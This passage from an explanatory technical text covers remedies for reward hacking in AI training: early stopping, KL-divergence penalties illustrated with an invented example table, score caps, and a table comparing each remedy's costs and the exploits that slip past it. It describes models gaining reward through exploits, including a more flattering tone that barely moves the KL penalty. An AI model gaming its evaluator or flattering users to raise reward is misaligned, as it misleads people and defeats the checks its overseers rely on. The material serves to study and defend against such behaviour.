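If the evaluator can't be made reliable enough, the designer can select less strongly. Stopping early may lose less quality than it seems to. In Gao and colleagues' formula for picking the best of n answers, true quality has made three quarters of its peak gain when the KL divergence is a quarter of its value at the peak.

It is hard to know when to stop training, because the score keeps rising. A check held back from training can show when true quality stops improving. Wang and colleagues also describe warning signs inside a model, such as a sharp fall in the size of the values in its last layer. They caution that if training uses such a sign directly, it can become another target for exploits.

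A distance penalty lets training continue but discourages moving away from a trusted starting policy. If the system maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, the best policy gives each answer its starting probability times exp(score/β), rescaled to sum to one. This is a single Hedge update with a learning rate of 1/β.

The table applies this to the earlier invented example, in which one answer in 1,000 is a worthless exploit that scores 10.

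| Penalty β | Average quality if there were no exploits | Share of exploits after training | Actual average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 93% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 12% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3% | 0.32 |

A strong penalty nearly eliminates the exploit but also loses most of the honest improvement. Picking the best of 100 answers does much better, with an average quality of 2.27, because the size of the exploit's lead doesn't affect which answer is picked. Capping the score also helps, because it limits that lead. With a cap of 4, which honest answers almost never exceed, a penalty of 1 leaves 3% exploits and an average quality of 0.97.

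KL divergence measures how much a model's answers have changed, but not whether the change was good. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can gain reward through a small change, such as a more flattering tone, that barely increases the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, the reward can rise without limit with almost no divergence.

### The remedies compared

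| Remedy | What it gives up | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Review and fuzzing before the run | Setup time | Flaws that nobody thought to test |
| Validity checks and new test inputs | Computation, and solutions that are fast but fragile | Violations of rules that no check covers |
| Comparison instead of scores | Information about the size of an improvement | Exploits that also win comparisons |
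| Barring flagged strategies | Trials, and honest strategies flagged by mistake | Exploits the detector misses |
| Penalizing flagged strategies | The same, plus honest ideas that resemble exploits | Exploits the detector misses |
| Updating the evaluator | Time for retesting or restarting | New exploits and shared mistakes |
| Held-back checks | Extra testing that doesn't directly improve any strategy | Flaws shared with the evaluator |
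| Weaker selection and early stopping | Part of the honest improvement | Exploits that are common from the start |
| Distance penalties | Part of the honest improvement | Exploits that require only a small change |
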